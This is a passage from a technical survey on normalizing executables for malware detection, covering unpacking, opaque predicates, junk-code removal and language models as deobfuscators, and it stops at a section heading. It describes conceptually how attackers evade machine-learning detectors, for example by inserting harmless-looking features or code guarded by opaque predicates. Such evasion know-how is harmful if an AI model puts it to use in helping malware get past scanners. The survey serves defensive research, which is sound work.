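where *p*(*b*) is the share of bytes with value *b* and the sum runs over all 256 values. Compressed or encrypted data comes close to the maximum of 8. One tool, PyPEiD, reports packing whenever a file's entropy exceeds 7. It caught only 1.4% of files packed with MEW, because long runs of zeros and large overlays lowered the average.

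Zhong and colleagues detected at least 99% of packed files in the test set by combining rules from several tools. But one of those rules treats any overlay as a sign of packing, and they did not measure how many unpacked programs the combination would mislabel. Such a detector is suitable for deciding when to try an unpacker, because a mistake only wastes time, but not for deciding which files to block.

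### Running a program until it executes new code

The 2005 normalizer by Christodorescu and colleagues works without recognizing the packer. It runs the file in an emulator, software that imitates a computer, and records every memory address the program writes to and the latest value there. Before each instruction runs, the emulator checks whether the program has written to that instruction's address. It stops at the first such instruction, because the program is about to execute code it has just generated.

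The normalizer then copies the file and inserts the recorded values at every address within the program's original memory range. It sets the copy's starting point to the address of the new code. If the result is itself packed, the normalizer repeats the procedure.

This works only if the new code does not overwrite existing code and the unpacking does not depend on the program's input or the computer it runs on. Malware that unpacks only on a particular date or machine violates the second condition. If the program finishes without executing new code, the normalizer returns the file unchanged.

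Christodorescu and colleagues used seven packers to make 90 variants of the Netsky and Beagle viruses, then tested the method on them. The table shows the percentage of variants that four commercial scanners detected.

| Scanner | Packed variants | Unpacked variants |
|---|---|---|
| Norton AntiVirus | 60.0 | 75.6 |
| McAfee VirusScan | 57.8 | 94.4 |
| Sophos Anti-Virus | 58.9 | 83.3 |
| ClamAV | 28.9 | 82.2 |

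Some signatures depended on the address where execution starts. Certain packers run set-up code before the original program, so the normalizer recorded the wrong starting address. When the researchers corrected it by hand, the scanners identified the viruses reliably. ClamAV also lacked signatures for some of the unpacked versions. The unoptimized prototype took about 10 to 15 seconds to unpack each file.

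The scanners already had signatures for these viruses, and the test included no harmless programs, so the results do not show how unpacking would affect a machine-learning detector. Such a detector might have more trouble with the normalizer's output, which starts as a copy of the packed file and keeps the restoring routine and compressed data wherever new code has not replaced them. A signature scanner can ignore these leftovers, but MalConv would process them with the rest of the file. The output also omits any code that the program unpacks into memory outside its original range.

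### Why a memory image is not the original file

A third method is to let the program run and copy its memory. *SoK: Deep Packer Inspection* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2015) describes several systems that do this. Renovo takes a snapshot each time it detects a new layer of unpacked code. OmniUnpack calls an antivirus scanner when a program is about to execute recently written memory. Other systems estimate when the original program has started, for example by watching for Windows functions that programs usually call first.

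The copy differs from the file the packer started with. Its sections are spaced as they were in memory, and Windows has already adjusted addresses inside it and filled in the locations of library functions. Variables may have changed since the program started. The original overlay is missing because Windows never loaded it.

Many packers also erase the import table and fetch the library functions with their own code. Christodorescu and colleagues did not recover the table, and this made no difference to the scanners they tested. A missing table would matter for EMBER, which uses imported functions as features, and even more for the detector of Wang and colleagues, which uses only imported functions.

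| Method | What it returns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format-specific unpacker | A program close to the original | The packer is new or the label is wrong |
| Running until new code executes | The packed file with new code written into it | The program never unpacks in the emulator |
| Memory capture | The contents of memory at one or more moments | The capture comes too early or too late |

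A normalizer *N* fails the condition *N*(*P*(*x*)) = *N*(*x*) if it returns a memory image for the packed program *P*(*x*) but the original file for the unpacked program *x*. A detector may then score the two differently, even when the unpacking worked perfectly. Capturing every program from memory would reduce the difference, as would training the detector on such captures, but the scanner would then have to run every file. Two captures of the same program can still differ if Windows loads it at different addresses or if one run gets further than the other. Removing these differences requires cleaning up the code after unpacking.

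### Layers and partial unpacking

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues measured how often real packers behave as unpackers assume. They traced 685 files made with 389 off-the-shelf packers. They also traced 6,088 malware samples from 2007 to 2014 made with what they call custom packers, which the usual identification tools did not recognize. They define a layer as code that an earlier layer has written to memory. The table gives the percentage of files of each type.

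| Type | How the original program appears in memory | Off-the-shelf | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine restores the whole program | 25.3 | 7.3 |
| II | Several routines run in sequence and restore the whole program | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| III | Several routines run in loops and restore the whole program | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| IV | The whole program appears, but packer code keeps running alongside it | 12.6 | 13.8 |
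| V | Pieces appear as the program needs them | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| VI | Each piece appears when needed and disappears after use | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The first four rows together cover about 99% of the custom-packed samples. In all of these, the whole program was in memory at some moment, so a single memory capture at that moment would have been enough.

It is often hard to tell when the original program has been unpacked. Many unpackers assume that the last layer of unpacked code contains it, but this was wrong for almost 10% of off-the-shelf packers and 14% of custom-packed malware. A file packed with ACProtect could have up to 216 layers, with the original program in the second. In that case, an unpacker that kept only the last layer would give the detector only packer code. Keeping every layer would include the program, but also a lot of packer code that could influence the detector's score.

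For Type V, a capture at the end of the run contains every piece of the program that ran, but the rest is still encrypted. Type VI requires many captures, which the unpacker then has to combine. Armadillo, for example, can use two processes. One runs the program, and the other decrypts one page of memory at a time, as the program reaches it.

The percentages probably understate the difficulty. When the researchers' system could not separate packer code from the original program, it classified the packer as Type III, so some harder cases may be counted in that row. The researchers selected custom-packed samples partly for high entropy, which some malware deliberately avoids. Another 1,641 samples met the selection criteria but showed no unpacking when run. The study found no clear trend towards more complex packers over the seven years, perhaps because a packer of average complexity already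 gave enough protection against automatic scanners.

### What a classifier learns from packed files

Unpacking would be unnecessary if a detector could classify packed files as they are. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with 56,543 features, including header values, imported functions, byte sequences and readable text. They report results for a random forest (a collection of decision trees), which performed best in most of their experiments.

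A classifier trained on unpacked harmless programs and packed malware wrongly flagged 23.40% of packed harmless programs, compared with 2.64% of unpacked ones. It had learned to treat packing as a sign of malware. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) warns that real training collections can lead classifiers to make the same mistake, because packing is much more common in their malicious files than in their harmless ones.

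Packing both classes does not solve the problem if they use different packers. In another experiment, the researchers trained the forest on harmless programs from four packers and malware from the other five, then tested it with the packers swapped between the two classes. Its accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they divided the packers. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so the forest was relying almost entirely on the packer.

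When both classes used the same mix of packers, the forest did much better. Trained only on packed files, it flagged 12.24% of harmless programs and missed 11.16% of malware. Packers evidently leave some useful information behind, but it may not be about what the program does. One important clue was whether the program's resources contained the header of a CAB archive, a Windows format for compressed files. This header appeared in 28,765 harmless files and only 2,428 malicious ones. Most packers left it intact, and malware can include it too.

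These clues worked poorly on new packers. When the researchers left one packer out of training and tested the forest on it, the false positive rate was 83.06% for kkrunchy, 47.49% for PECompact and 43.65% for tElock. For the other six packers it ranged from about 5% to 17%. A forest trained on all nine missed about 42% of packed malware collected outside the laboratory.

AES-Encrypter hides nearly everything in the files it packs. The random forest classified 72.67% of these files correctly, mainly because the harmless programs in the collection were larger. Accuracy fell to 50% when file size and entropy were removed and the byte and text features were selected from a balanced collection. At that accuracy, a detector can flag all files from the packer or none, but it cannot tell the malicious files from the harmless ones.

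A fairly trained random forest detector was also easy to mislead. The researchers took 2,494 malicious files that it had caught and inserted byte sequences and text more common in harmless programs. They added about 34 such features per file on average, and 2,483 of the files escaped detection.

### Common packers can make malware easier to detect

Packing doesn't always help an attacker. In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) submitted 95 malicious programs to VirusTotal before and after packing them with UPX. The median number of antivirus products that detected a program rose from 55 to 59 out of 68.

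Some products may have unpacked the files, while others may have treated UPX itself as suspicious. Results from Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that suspicion of UPX is part of the explanation. In 2019 they sent VirusTotal 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs packed with each packer, and recorded the verdicts of six machine-learning engines whose vendors described them as using only static features. The table gives the percentages that the engines flagged after UPX packing.

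| Engine | Harmless programs flagged | Malicious programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.37 | 77.64 |
| 2 | 70.04 | 69.38 |
| 3 | 76.04 | 76.28 |
| 4 | 82.80 | 82.99 |
| 5 | 67.34 | 66.93 |
| 6 | 85.54 | 86.02 |

Each engine flagged harmless and malicious UPX-packed programs at almost the same rate, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. An attacker who adds UPX to malware that already escapes detection may therefore expose it, but publishers who pack legitimate software with UPX risk having it flagged too. Because researchers often label training files using VirusTotal's verdicts, a harmless packed program can also end up labeled as malware in the next detector's training data.

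The UPX result applies to a well-known packer and to malware that most products already detected. It does not show that a custom packer would backfire too.

### Does unpacking improve classification?

Zhong and colleagues provide recent evidence that packed malware can be unpacked before it is classified. They tested 14 methods for sorting malware into 46 categories on about 27,000 samples. After they corrected the packer labels and applied the matching unpackers, average precision rose by 13.6 percentage points. Precision is the share of files assigned to a category that belong there.

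One neural network accounted for much of the increase, rising from 0.01% to 95.3%. The other 13 methods gained 7.4 points on average. VisUnpac, one of the best, rose from 96.6% to 99.7%. It had confused samples from two categories packed with NSPack, and distinguished them much better once they were unpacked.

The experiment shows that unpacking recovers evidence that packing had hidden. All of the categories were types of malware or unwanted software, so it does not measure false alarms on harmless programs. Unpacking might help a detector that separates malicious from harmless software more or less than it helped in this experiment.

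### Private virtual machines

Some protectors use code virtualization, which never restores the original code. They translate the code into instructions for an invented processor and attach an interpreter to run them. Waiting for the program to write and execute new machine code does not recover the original code, because the interpreter reads the translated instructions as data. A memory capture can reveal text, settings and any code the protector left untranslated, but the rest is still in the invented processor's instructions.

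To recover that code, a normalizer would have to work out what each invented instruction does and translate the program back. In 2015, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues left such protectors out of their six types and described them as a separate, unsolved problem. Themida is a protector that uses virtualization. Zhong and colleagues used checks taken from unpackers to raise the share of Themida files they could identify in their main collection from 8.6% to 97.1%, but identifying the protector does not recover the original code.

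### Programs that detect analysis

Emulators and sandboxes can unpack a program only if it doesn't block analysis. According to Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware*, antivirus companies introduced unpacking emulators, and criminals soon developed countermeasures. For example, the packers tElock and Armadillo can stop a program when they detect a debugger, a tool for following a program step by step.

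This kind of failure is easy to miss. Aghakhani and colleagues checked malware for packing with a commercial sandbox, a second system that ran the files, and several signature tools. These checks found no packing in 5,752 samples, but when the researchers examined 20 of them by hand, they found unpacking code in 18. A normalizer could have returned such files unchanged, and the detector would have scored them as if they were not packed.

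### Block, pass or analyse further?

When a scanner knows that unpacking has failed, blocking the file is the simplest response, but it is difficult to do without false alarms. Suppose a share *h* of harmless programs is packed and the unpacker succeeds on a share *s* of those. Blocking the failures gives a false positive rate of at least

*h*(1 − *s*).

If half of harmless programs are packed, the highest figure in the security company's data, the unpacker must succeed on 98% of the packed ones to keep this rate at 1%. Any false positives from the detector itself would then push the rate above 1%.

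Blocking only certain packers is safer. Virus Bulletin's *Exepacker blacklisting* (2007) argues for blocking custom packers that malware authors have never released publicly, and reports no false positives from that group. Someone must establish that no legitimate company uses the packer, and the scanner must identify it correctly. This approach does not work for packers used on both legitimate software and malware. Aghakhani and colleagues cite a study of 3 million downloads in which more than half of the 69 packers were used on both harmless and malicious software.

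A valid digital signature could exempt legitimate packed programs from blocking. But malware such as Stuxnet and Flame also carried valid signatures, so exempting every signed file would let some malware through.

Allowing every file that cannot be unpacked avoids these false alarms, but an attacker who finds a packer the normalizer cannot handle can then use it to get all their malware through. Scoring the packed file as it is offers some protection against familiar packers, but the experiments with withheld packers show that it offers much less against new ones.

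The scanner can also run the file in a sandbox and judge it by what it does. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) notes that most detection engines lack the resources to run programs, so this is practical only if few files need it. The scanner's time limit restricts how many files it can run.

Suppose a scanner receives 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and unpacking fails on 2% of the harmless files and 20% of the malicious ones. Blocking every file that fails to unpack would stop 20 malicious files and 198 harmless ones. Running those 218 files in a sandbox instead would raise about two false alarms if the sandbox wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If the attackers all switch to a packer that the normalizer cannot unpack, the sandbox receives all 100 malicious files, including any that detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful while running in it.

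## Can a model be limited to the parts of a file that affect execution?

After unpacking and cleaning, a program can still contain an injected section or functions that never run, and an attacker can use either to influence the detector. A stricter normalizer would give the detector only the parts of the file that affect execution. There are at least four ways to decide which parts those are, and they give different answers even in simple cases.

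### Four standards of relevance

The loosest standard keeps every byte that Windows loads into memory. A stricter one keeps only the sections that the section table marks as executable, which means the processor may run their contents as instructions. A normalizer can apply either standard by reading the file's headers.

The reachability standard keeps the instructions that some run of the program could reach from the entry point, the address where execution starts. The influence standard keeps any code or data that can change what the program does. *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection*, a 2007 follow-up by Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues to their earlier paper, defines a program's relevant behaviour more precisely, as the mapping from its inputs to outputs such as file operations, network traffic and interaction with the user. Side effects such as the contents of the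 processor's cache do not count. On this definition, a byte is influential if overwriting it would change the relevant output for at least one input.

The table shows whether each standard keeps five kinds of content, assuming a file with ordinary section alignment.

| Content | Loaded into memory | Marked executable | Reachable from the entry point | Influences behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | No | No | No | Only if the program reads its own file |
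| Injected section of harmless code | Yes | If the attacker marks it executable | No | No |
| Unreachable function | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Branch that never runs but looks as if it might | Yes | Yes | No, but an analysis may keep it | No |
| Configuration string | Yes | Usually not | No, because it is data | Yes |

A normalizer that keeps only executable sections deletes a configuration string that the malware needs, such as the address of the server it contacts. It also keeps a function that the malware never calls.

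The influence standard matches the goal best, but no algorithm can apply it exactly to every program. The standard can also keep more of the file than expected. If a program checksums its own code and stops when the result is wrong, every byte the checksum covers is influential, even in functions that never run.

### Masking sections without instructions

Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that comes close to limiting a model to a file's executable content. They used IDA Pro, a disassembler that translates machine code into readable instructions, to find sections that contained no instructions, and overwrote those sections with zeros before classification. They did not rely on the permissions in the section table, which an attacker can set.

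They tested this against an earlier attack by Kreuk and colleagues, which adds bytes that the program never executes. The attack's success rate fell below 15%, except against Endgame, a publicly available network similar to MalConv. After masking, the detectors still caught 99% of malicious programs, but they also flagged about 7% of harmless ones, which is too many for an antivirus product.

Masking had almost no effect on the study's own attack, which rewrites working code. The attack still got malware past MalConv 92% of the time, because the bytes it altered were in sections that contained instructions.

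An injected section of harmless code also survives because it contains instructions, as does a section with a few instructions and a megabyte of filler. A normalizer could mask individual bytes instead of whole sections, but it would depend on the disassembler to distinguish code from data. Disassemblers make mistakes here because many sequences of data bytes also form valid instructions.

### What the model loses without data

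Masking can remove text strings, the import table and resources, which can be a significant loss. For example, a fragment of the Netsky virus published by Christodorescu and colleagues in 2005 gets the location of the Windows system folder and builds a path ending in "services.exe", where the virus will install a copy of itself.

In the machine code, the Windows function and the file name appear only as addresses. The function's name is in the import table, and "services.exe" is in the program's data. If a normalizer masks both, the model receives a few calls and a routine that joins pieces of text, which could belong to almost any program. Without the file's resources, the model also cannot recognize a second program stored inside the first, or a program that uses a document's icon.

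Data can also remain reliable evidence when an attacker changes the code. In the 2005 experiments, Norton AntiVirus and ClamAV detected all 3,000 Beagle.Y variants with reordered instructions, even without normalization. Their signatures matched the virus's data, which the reordering left unchanged.

As a compromise, a normalizer could keep the data that reachable code refers to. It would keep the configuration string, because an instruction contains its address, and delete an injected section that no instruction refers to. It could likewise keep only the names of imported functions that reachable code calls.

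This rule can delete too much or too little. If a program calculates an address while it runs, the normalizer may miss the reference and delete data that the program needs. An attacker can also make the normalizer keep injected data by adding an instruction that reads the data and ignores the result. To exclude that data, the normalizer has to determine whether it affects any output, which is what the influence standard requires.

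### Static analysis keeps too much and a single run too little

To find reachable code without running a program, an analyser starts at the entry point and follows every jump and call. At each condition, it follows both outcomes unless it can prove that one is impossible. It therefore keeps branches that no run takes. Suppose a program reads a number, squares it and tests whether the result is negative. An analyser that cannot prove that a square is never negative will keep the code for the negative case.

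Jumps to calculated addresses also make it harder to tell which code can run. An analyser that considers only the destinations it can determine may miss code that runs, but avoiding this risk means treating many locations as possible destinations. The tool that Christodorescu and colleagues built in 2007 handled only a limited class of such jumps, mainly those that take their destination from a table.

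Running the program avoids these guesses but covers only what happens in that run. Malware may wait for a particular date or a command from its operator, and the code that depends on that trigger won't run until then. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths, and each run follows one. One run is often enough to unpack a program, but the unpacked program may behave differently from run to run.

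Let *E* be the code that ran in one test, *R* the code that could run, and *S* the code that static analysis considers reachable. If the analysis misses nothing, then

*E* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *S*.

An attacker can fill the part of *S* outside *R* with harmless-looking code, and a normalizer that keeps *S* will pass that code to the detector. A normalizer that keeps only *E* removes it but also deletes anything in *R* that is outside *E*, which may include all the malicious code. Deleting too much is usually worse for a detector than keeping too much, because it destroys evidence. More test runs enlarge *E*, but nobody can be sure they have found every trigger.

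Symbolic execution examines many paths through a program without choosing particular inputs. It represents each input by a symbol, collects the conditions along a path, and uses a solver to check whether any input satisfies them all. If none does, the path is impossible. But the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches. Feng and Saha (2025), in *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, used the symbolic execution tool KLEE and had to discard programs with too many paths. The programs they kept had at most 829 lines.

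### Opaque predicates

An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the attacker knows but an analyser has difficulty working out. Feng and Saha illustrate the idea with a condition equivalent to

*y*² − *y*² + 1 > 0,

which is true for every *y*. Simple algebra is enough to remove this one. Lucas and colleagues note that harder versions often rest on NP-hard problems, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case.

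An opaque predicate can guard a branch that never runs but that static analysis keeps. The attacker can put any code there, including code copied from harmless software. Opaque predicates can also protect junk instructions from removal. If those instructions would change the program's memory if the condition went the other way, a conservative normalizer has to keep them.

In 2007, Christodorescu and colleagues wrote that opaque predicates did not yet appear in real-world obfuscation tools, which disguise code while preserving its behaviour. Opaque predicates are now easy to obtain. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) lists them among the functions of Tigress, one of four common obfuscation tools used to build its test collection.

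Christodorescu and colleagues suggested running programs to find possible opaque predicates. A condition with the same outcome in every run would be a candidate. But malware's check for a command from its operator also has the same outcome in every run until the command arrives, so deleting the unused branch would delete the code that carries out the command.

Some conditions can be true or false but almost always give the same result. Lucas and colleagues call these evasive predicates and give an example in which the rare result has a probability of 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. Even a perfect analyser would keep the extra code that depends on such a condition, because the code can run and would then change the program's behaviour. The attacker accepts that the malware will occasionally crash.

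A normalizer could ignore code that has a negligible chance of running. This requires estimating how likely each input is on a victim's computer, which is hard for malware aimed at one organization because a trigger that almost never occurs elsewhere may be certain to occur on that organization's computers.

### Restoring order and removing junk

When an attacker changes the instructions that run, a normalizer has to give equivalent versions the same form.

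One common disguise cuts the code into pieces, shuffles them and connects them with jumps so that the instructions still run in their original order. The 2005 normalizer reverses this by building a control flow graph, which links each instruction to those that can run next. If an instruction can be reached only through unconditional jumps, one of those jumps is unnecessary. The normalizer replaces that jump with the code it leads to, and repeats this until no unnecessary jumps remain.

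Christodorescu and colleagues demonstrate this on a disguised unpacking routine of 22 instructions. The first four instructions to run, other than jumps, are on lines 14, 8, 4 and 20. Restoring the order removes 11 jumps. Another four instructions together add 1 to a value and subtract it again, so the normalizer deletes them too, leaving seven instructions.

To find such junk, the normalizer examines blocks of code with a single entry and a single exit. A block is junk if it produces no relevant output and leaves memory and registers as they were. The 2007 version applies up to four tests:

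- It compares the block with known junk patterns.
- It runs the block on random values, which can prove that the block has an effect but not that it has none.
- It asks a theorem prover whether every value stays the same. This test cannot handle loops.
- It uses a model checker, which can follow loops for a limited number of steps.

If no test shows that the block is junk, the normalizer keeps it. This protects working code but leaves complicated junk in place, especially junk with loops.

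A normalizer can sometimes remove junk in more than one way. Suppose a program adds 1 to a number, subtracts 1, adds 2 and subtracts 1. Deleting the first two steps leaves "add 2, subtract 1", while deleting the last three leaves "add 1". Christodorescu and colleagues delete the largest block of junk in such cases. The result may differ from the original malware, so they create signatures from normalized samples.

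The order-restoring step is easier to disrupt than this example suggests. Unreachable code can add false links to the control flow graph, making an unnecessary jump look necessary. Opaque predicates make these links difficult to remove. If the normalizer misjudges which code is reachable, it may therefore fail to put the code that does run back in order.

### Tests with virus scanners

In 2005, Christodorescu and colleagues tested both normalization steps on variants of Beagle.Y. With reordering applied to 90% of the program, Sophos Anti-Virus detected none of 1,000 variants before normalization and all of them afterwards. With junk code inserted at the same rate, detection rose from 4.4% to 100%.

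The 2007 study used ten viruses, with 712 reordered variants and 570 variants containing junk. The table shows the percentage of variants that each of four scanners detected before normalization when the disguise covered 90% of the program. After normalization, every scanner detected every variant.

| Scanner | Reordered code | Inserted junk |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee VirusScan | 40.7 | 25.0 |
| Sophos Anti-Virus | 10.0 | 7.5 |
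| Norton AntiVirus | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| ClamAV | 75.5 | 76.5 |

These results show that the normalizer could restore the parts of known viruses that the signatures matched, but not that all variants had identical normal forms, as a guarantee requires. The researchers created the disguises themselves, and in 2005 they used only the unconditional jumps that their normalizer was built to remove. The tests included no harmless programs.

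The method was too slow for routine scanning. Restoring the order took 10 to 20 seconds per file, and removing junk took about three minutes. The disassembler also made errors that someone had to correct by hand before the normalizer could produce a working program.

### Using a compiler's methods

Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, have methods for removing wasteful instructions. Bruschi and colleagues used these methods in 2006 to reverse the changes made by MetaPHOR, a virus that rewrites itself.

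Their normalizer first translates each machine instruction into a form that lists all its effects. It then replaces intermediate values with the expressions that produced them, simplifies those expressions algebraically, and deletes calculations whose results the program never uses. If it can work out the result of a condition, it also deletes the branch that cannot run. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, because each step can allow another to make further changes. For instance, simplifying an expression may reveal that a condition is always true.

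The researchers collected 114 samples of the virus and normalized the routine that decrypts its main code. They described each routine by seven counts, including direct calls, conditional jumps and the connections in its control flow graph. The distance between two routines *a* and *b* was

√ Σ (*m*ᵢ,ₐ − *m*ᵢ,ᵦ)²,

where *m*ᵢ is the *i*th count and the sum runs over all seven. The table compares the samples with the original routine, and also includes normalized functions from harmless system programs.

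| Distance from the original | Virus samples before normalization | Virus samples after normalization | Harmless functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 29 | 85 | 0 |
| 1.0–1.9 | 9 | 19 | 4 |
| 2.0–2.9 | 38 | 2 | 28 |
| 3.0–3.9 | 4 | 7 | 44 |
| 4.0–4.9 | 21 | 1 | 46 |
| Above 4.9 | 13 | 0 | 827 |

Normalization removed about 57% of the instructions. Most of the remaining differences arose because the disassembler had read meaningless bytes after the end of the routine as instructions. The normalizer also kept some temporary values in memory because it could not determine whether another instruction used them.

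A scanner that flagged every function with a distance below 2 would catch 104 of the 114 samples and flag four harmless functions. The paper reports 1,000 harmless functions, but its counts add up to 949. Four in 949 is a high rate because a program contains many functions. If false matches occurred independently at that rate, a harmless program with 200 functions would have a 57% chance of at least one. A threshold of 1 would avoid all false matches in this test but catch only 85 samples.

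The virus routines took less than a second each. Ordinary functions took between 0.2 and 8 seconds, so a program with 200 functions could take from 40 seconds to nearly half an hour.

### Choosing one version of equivalent code

Removing waste does not settle which of two equally efficient versions should be the standard one. Lucas and colleagues addressed this for changes that keep the code the same length. These changes replace instructions with equivalents, swap registers, reorder independent instructions, or change the order in which a function saves registers. If [*x*] is the set of programs that the changes can produce from *x*, the normal form is

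norm(*x*) = the member of [*x*] that comes first in dictionary order,

with byte values in place of letters. All members of the set have the same normal form, so exact normalization would meet the condition for a guarantee.

The first member is hard to find because swapping registers and reordering instructions may each move a program later in the order, even though doing both moves it earlier. A search that accepts only improvements would never find that combination, so the algorithm restarts from a random version whenever it gets stuck.

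For two medium-sized programs, 2,000 rounds were enough to reach the same result every time. The researchers considered this too slow for a scanner and used 10 rounds in their experiment. Before normalization, Endgame misclassified 62% of the altered malware and 74% of the altered harmless programs. After normalization, it misclassified 3% of the altered malware and 0% of the altered harmless programs, and its accuracy on unaltered programs did not change.

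With only 10 rounds, two versions of a program can still have different normal forms, so the experiment shows a strong practical effect but doesn't guarantee a match. The experiment also covers only these four kinds of change. An attacker can avoid the defence by moving code elsewhere and adding instructions protected by opaque predicates.

### A normalizer that learns what to remove

Writing rules for every disguise takes a lot of work. *DRLDO* (Sewak, Sahay and Rathore, 2021) instead trains a normalizer by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its choices according to a numerical reward. The system edits counts of 1,612 kinds of instruction in the program, not the program itself, and usually changes one count by 1 at each step.

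The reward is higher when an existing detector assigns the edited list a higher probability of malware. The researchers trained the system on disguised malware that this detector had missed, giving each sample a probability below 0.5. After about 2,000 training episodes, the average probability had risen to about 0.6.

A later review by the same researchers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Threat Detection and Protection* (2022), reports instead that the detector now caught 60% of the variants it had previously missed. That figure is doubtful because the original paper gives 0.6 as an average probability, which does not establish a detection rate. The detector would catch every variant if each scored 0.6, but only half if half scored 0.9 and the other half 0.3.

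A more serious problem is that the reward trains the system to make its input look malicious. The reported results cover only malware, and the system might do the same to harmless programs, which would raise false alarms.

Sewak and colleagues argue that the system removes the disguise, because the edited lists had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the original malware. But a few very common instructions can dominate this measure, and differences in overall scale don't affect it. Two lists with a correlation of 0.99 can therefore still receive different verdicts.

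### Language models as normalizers

Language models can rewrite disguised code without a separate rule for each disguise, but they can make mistakes. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) describes how GPT-4o tried to simplify machine code in which a tool had replaced simple calculations with longer equivalents. The model introduced operations and constants that were not in the program, and reduced one necessary calculation to zero.

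Feng and Saha measured such errors on C source code. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on pairs of disguised and original programs, then tested whether the model's output compiled. They also gave each output a semantic score from 0 to 100, based on whether KLEE generated a similar number of test cases for it and the original.

For disguised arithmetic, 30 of 32 outputs compiled and the average score was 86.08. For opaque predicates, 24 of 32 compiled and the score was 61.67. Adding KLEE's analysis of the original program raised the opaque-predicate score to 67.98, but a scanner would not have the original to analyse. The scores measure correctness imperfectly, since two programs can generate the same number of test cases and do different things.

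Code that compiles may still be wrong. Before fine-tuning, the same model produced compilable code for 31 of 33 programs with opaque predicates, but its semantic score was only 52.26.

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* tested models on decompiled code, which is source code approximately reconstructed from a compiled program. Decompiled code usually cannot run, so the researchers estimated how closely its meaning matched the original's. Their score combined a neural network's similarity measure with a comparison of features such as function calls and return values. The table gives these scores as percentages for two disguises.

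| Version of the code | Replaced instructions | Opaque predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised code, before any model | 86.15 | 69.97 |
| After Qwen3 | 87.54 | 78.85 |
| After ChatDEOB | 82.63 | 80.12 |
| After GPT-4o | 79.03 | 66.63 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 | 81.61 | 63.08 |

ChatDEOB, which was trained specifically for this task, helped most with opaque predicates. Seven of the ten language models moved code with opaque predicates further from the original, and eight did the same to code with replaced instructions. When the code combined six obfuscation techniques, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.89% and ChatDEOB 58.30%.

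The researchers also tested 500 malware functions that they had recompiled with obfuscation. DeepSeek-R1 reduced a standard measure of the code's complexity by about 60% but had trouble preserving the meaning of obfuscated arithmetic. ChatDEOB preserved meaning best. Simpler code helps a human analyst, who can check it against the original, but a detector would classify the simplified code with any mistakes still in it.

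All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make far fewer errors. But even an accurate model may not reduce two variants to the same code, because it can rewrite each one correctly but differently.

In a safer design, a language model would propose simplifications, and the normalizer would apply only those that another program can prove correct. The tool GooMBA already uses a solver to check its own simplifications of arithmetic and logic. A solver would reject operations the model invented, but when it cannot prove the outcome of an opaque predicate, the normalizer has to keep the branch, even if the model correctly predicted that the branch never runs.

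## Where do attackers go when the unused regions are closed?

After a cleaner normalizes the overlay, the gaps and the headers, an attacker can still inject a section, which cleaning leaves in place, or change the code that runs. The defender's gain depends on how well these other changes work and how much effort they take. Wang and colleagues measured this most clearly, in an experiment on source code that let the attacker use seven kinds of change their normalizer did not cover.

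### A test with seven transformations left open

The experiment concerned authorship attribution, which means identifying who wrote a program from its style. The data were 1,632 C++ files by 204 people who had each solved the same eight problems in a Google programming contest. The researchers trained a model on seven problems and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each problem had served as the test. Every test therefore contained one file per author.

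The attacker tried to make the model name the wrong author. An earlier study by Quiring and colleagues supplied 42 transformations that change how a program is written without changing what it does, such as turning one kind of loop into another. It also supplied an algorithm that searches for an effective sequence of them. Wang and colleagues chose 35 of the 42 for the normalizer to cover because they were easier to normalize.

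The table gives the percentage of files that an LSTM, a neural network that reads its input in sequence, attributed to the right author. An attacker who knows the normalizer runs every candidate through it during the search, looking for one that still fools the model.

| Attacker | No defence | Adversarial training | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| 35 transformations, unaware of the normalizer | 21.1 | 30.8 | 73.7 |
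| 35 transformations, knows the normalizer | 21.1 | 30.8 | 71.2 |
| All 42 transformations, knows the normalizer | 0.9 | 25.2 | 49.9 |

If normalization were exact, the first three figures in the last column would be equal. They fall from 78.7% to 71.2%, so some versions of the same program must have received different normal forms.

Knowing about the normalizer gained the attacker only 2.5 percentage points. The seven uncovered transformations gained another 21, and the attack used them most of the time. The normalized model still named the right author for about half of the 204 files in each test, compared with about two files for the undefended model. The seven transformations disguised only some of the authors. A random forest with the same normalizer was less accurate, at 37.3%, and its accuracy varied a good deal between the eight tests.

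Adversarial training was a poor substitute for normalization. The full attack was too slow to use in training, so the researchers used a weaker version. The resulting model was about 60% accurate against that version but only 30.8% accurate against the full attack. Training it took more than 20 days, while normalization added less than 12 hours.

Malware attackers will probably also use whatever changes the normalizer still allows. Blocking most changes can probably still help, because the remaining ones do not work on every program.

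The size of the effect in this experiment does not carry over to malware. Any of 203 wrong names counted as a success, whereas a malware author needs one particular wrong answer, "harmless", which should be harder to get. In other ways, attackers have it easier with malware. The experiment had a complete list of 42 transformations, and nobody has such a list for malware. The normalizer also worked on source code, which software can parse reliably, while a scanner has only machine code and a disassembler that sometimes mistakes data for instructions.

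The choice of the 35 also matters because the seven left open took more work to normalize, and a scanner's developers are likely to make the same choice. They will clean overlays first because that is easy, leaving attackers with the changes that are hardest to undo.

### Moving into working code

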